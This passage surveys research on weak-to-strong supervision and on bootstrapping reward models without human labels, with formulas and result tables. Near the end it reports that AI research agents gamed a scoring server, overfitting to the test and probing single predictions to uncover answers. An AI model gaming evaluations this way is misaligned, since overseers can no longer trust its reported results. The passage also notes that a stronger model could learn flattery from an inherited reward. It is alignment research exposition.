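A group of weak models may make better labels than any one of them. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adapts *boosting*, an older method in which each new model's training gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. The weak models train on easy questions, which people can answer, and then label hard questions to train a strong model.

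When the group chooses each word of an answer, more accurate models get more weight. If ε is a model's error rate and ε₀ is the error rate before training, its weight is

α = log((1 − ε)/ε) − log((1 − ε₀)/ε₀)

A model that hasn't improved on its starting point gets no weight, and the process stops when a new model fails to improve. If the error rate was 50% before training, a model that lowers it to 40% gets a weight of about 0.4, and one that lowers it to 20% gets about 1.4. With labels from the group, strong students improved by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of question and by a little over 2% on harder ones. These were question-answering tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a group of weak judges might affect a reward model.

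Boosting makes models differ by training them on different mistakes, whereas *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used models that already differed. A policy attempted each mathematics problem several times and then trained on the attempts that matched a target answer. The table shows how much each kind of target improved the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test.

| Target answer | Improvement |
|---|---|
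| The policy's own most common answer | 1.5 points |
| The consensus of other models | 4.5 points |
| The correct answer | 5.5 points |

Other models are less likely to share the policy's consistent mistakes, so their consensus provided most of the benefit of an answer key. This is encouraging evidence about behaviour, since the researchers trained and tested the policy. It also gives reason to doubt that a team of identical copies can supply an equally good reward.

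Both methods build a better overseer out of weak ones, so they are amplification in a loose sense. But every model works on the whole question instead of a part of it, and neither method can produce a judgement that is beyond all its models.

*Trust Functions* (2026) improves a weak teacher's labels by discarding many of them. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity during labeling to predict whether each label is right. The student trains only on labels that the network rates as likely to be right, then becomes the teacher of a larger student. This chain produced better final models than training the strongest student directly on the weakest teacher's labels. Intermediate models had not helped reward models in 2023, but filtering may make such a chain work by keeping some copied mistakes from reaching the next student. However, the filtering network must itself learn which labels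 are right, which will be hard for questions that nobody can judge.

### A reward extracted from a small model

The most literal form of bootstrapping uses a reward from a weaker model to train a stronger policy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this without training a separate reward model.

They started with two versions of a small model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference between the versions shows what the training encouraged:

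Δ = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If training raised the probability of a step in a solution from 2% to 6%, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and if it lowered the probability from 6% to 2%, Δ is about −1.1. The strong model writes its own solutions and receives Δ as the reward for each step, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This works because of a known result about reinforcement learning with such a penalty. If r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and the small model has learned as well as it possibly could, then

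Δ = r/β − a constant that is the same for every answer to a question

The reward used to train the small model can therefore be recovered from its two versions, up to a scale factor. Both versions share the small model's general weaknesses, so the subtraction mostly removes them.

In the main experiment, the small model had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition after its own training. The table shows how training with its reward affected other models.

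| Student | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Two of the students were already better than the small model and still improved when trained with rewards from it. When R1-Distill-7B instead learned to imitate the small model, its score fell to about 50%.

Feng and colleagues therefore give a strong positive answer about behaviour, but it applies to a favourable case, because the small model's original reward came from checking its answers to mathematics problems. The formula would recover a bad reward just as accurately. If raters who preferred flattering reports had trained the small model, a stronger model would learn to flatter them more skilfully.

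This procedure transfers a reward from one model to another without improving the reward. It isn't amplification, because no team takes part.

### Models that label their own data

The supervisor may not need to be a different model. Jin and colleagues describe work on *self-rewarding* models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The policy judges its own answers and trains on those judgements. In a follow-up that year, Wu and colleagues added a *meta-judge* to evaluate the judgements. *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V4* later used versions of self-judgement to train large commercial models.

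Besides majority voting, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes using the model's own confidence as a simple reward for questions with a definite answer. This works only if the model is usually right when it is confident.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a more careful method called internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of labels that make sense together. To test a set, the researchers hide each label in turn and ask the model to predict it from the others. They then calculate

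score = α × predictability − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels mark which solutions are correct, the model can recognise the pattern and predict a hidden label. If the labels are random, there is no pattern to recognise. Marking every solution as correct would also be easy to predict, but then two different answers to the same problem would both be marked correct, which counts as a contradiction.

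Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method starts with about eight random ones. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones for judging arithmetic solutions and spotting common misconceptions. On preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the correct answer was the majority choice of four people, it worked better than training on labels from individual people. The model had apparently learned what people generally prefer, while each rater's labels also reflected that rater's own mistakes and tastes.

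Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a preference the model had no way to discover. They counted any poem containing the word "sun" as better than one without it, but asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels were no better than chance. A city's unusual concern for punctuality would be the same kind of preference. The model would produce consistent labels based on what most people want from trains, and its score would not show that this city wants something else.

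They then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants, each with a different reward model. A version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which answer was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs, and the first reward model learned from those labels. The second learned from human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

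This is the best evidence so far that a reward model can train a good general assistant without human labels. However, the assistants were graded by another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. It scored the two assistants equally, but any blind spots it shared with the unsupervised reward model would not have shown up in the scores. The method gets a model to apply judgement it already has and doesn't make it a more capable judge, so it could be a good starting point for amplification but not a substitute for it.

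*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, added a bootstrapping step. A model labelled 4,000 examples itself, and a first reward model learned from them. That reward model labelled the rest of the data, and a final reward model learned from all of it. The final reward model made correct moral judgements 71.3–75.4% of the time, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. The researchers then used both reward models to train assistants.

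### Nine AI agents and one score

By April 2026, AI systems were also doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each agent had its own workspace and a different vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared results on a forum and could submit predictions to a server that returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

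The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that answer A is better, but the weak model chooses B and is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. The two possibilities then have relative weights of

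A: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28  B: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The probability that A is better falls from 70% to 61%. The method trains the student on these corrected probabilities, then repeats the process with the student's improved estimates in place of the original ones. Like the other successful methods, it relies heavily on what the strong model has already learned.

The figure of 97% is probably too high. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they could train many versions of a model and keep whichever happened to score best on the test. Some also cheated in ways the researchers had not expected, such as changing a single prediction to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. A reward model faces the same kind of pressure from a policy,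 and usually nobody inspects each answer.

Tests on new data are more informative. Changing only the best method's settings, the researchers reached a PGR of 94% on judging mathematics and 47% on judging code, where earlier methods had managed around 20%. A second method reached 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The agents had therefore found at least one method that works beyond the dataset they developed it on.

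It is less clear that the methods work on large models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved accuracy by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 78%, so the researchers have not run the same test on the method that reached 97%. They suspect there was a better way to ask the strong model for its opinion, since they allowed it only a one-letter answer with no reasoning.

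Anthropic hopes to use such methods to train AI researchers to judge work that has no simple score. AI agents would then be improving the training of the models that evaluate them, which is bootstrapping in the full sense. So far the agents have only made the judge more accurate, and no one has reported training a policy with the improved judge.
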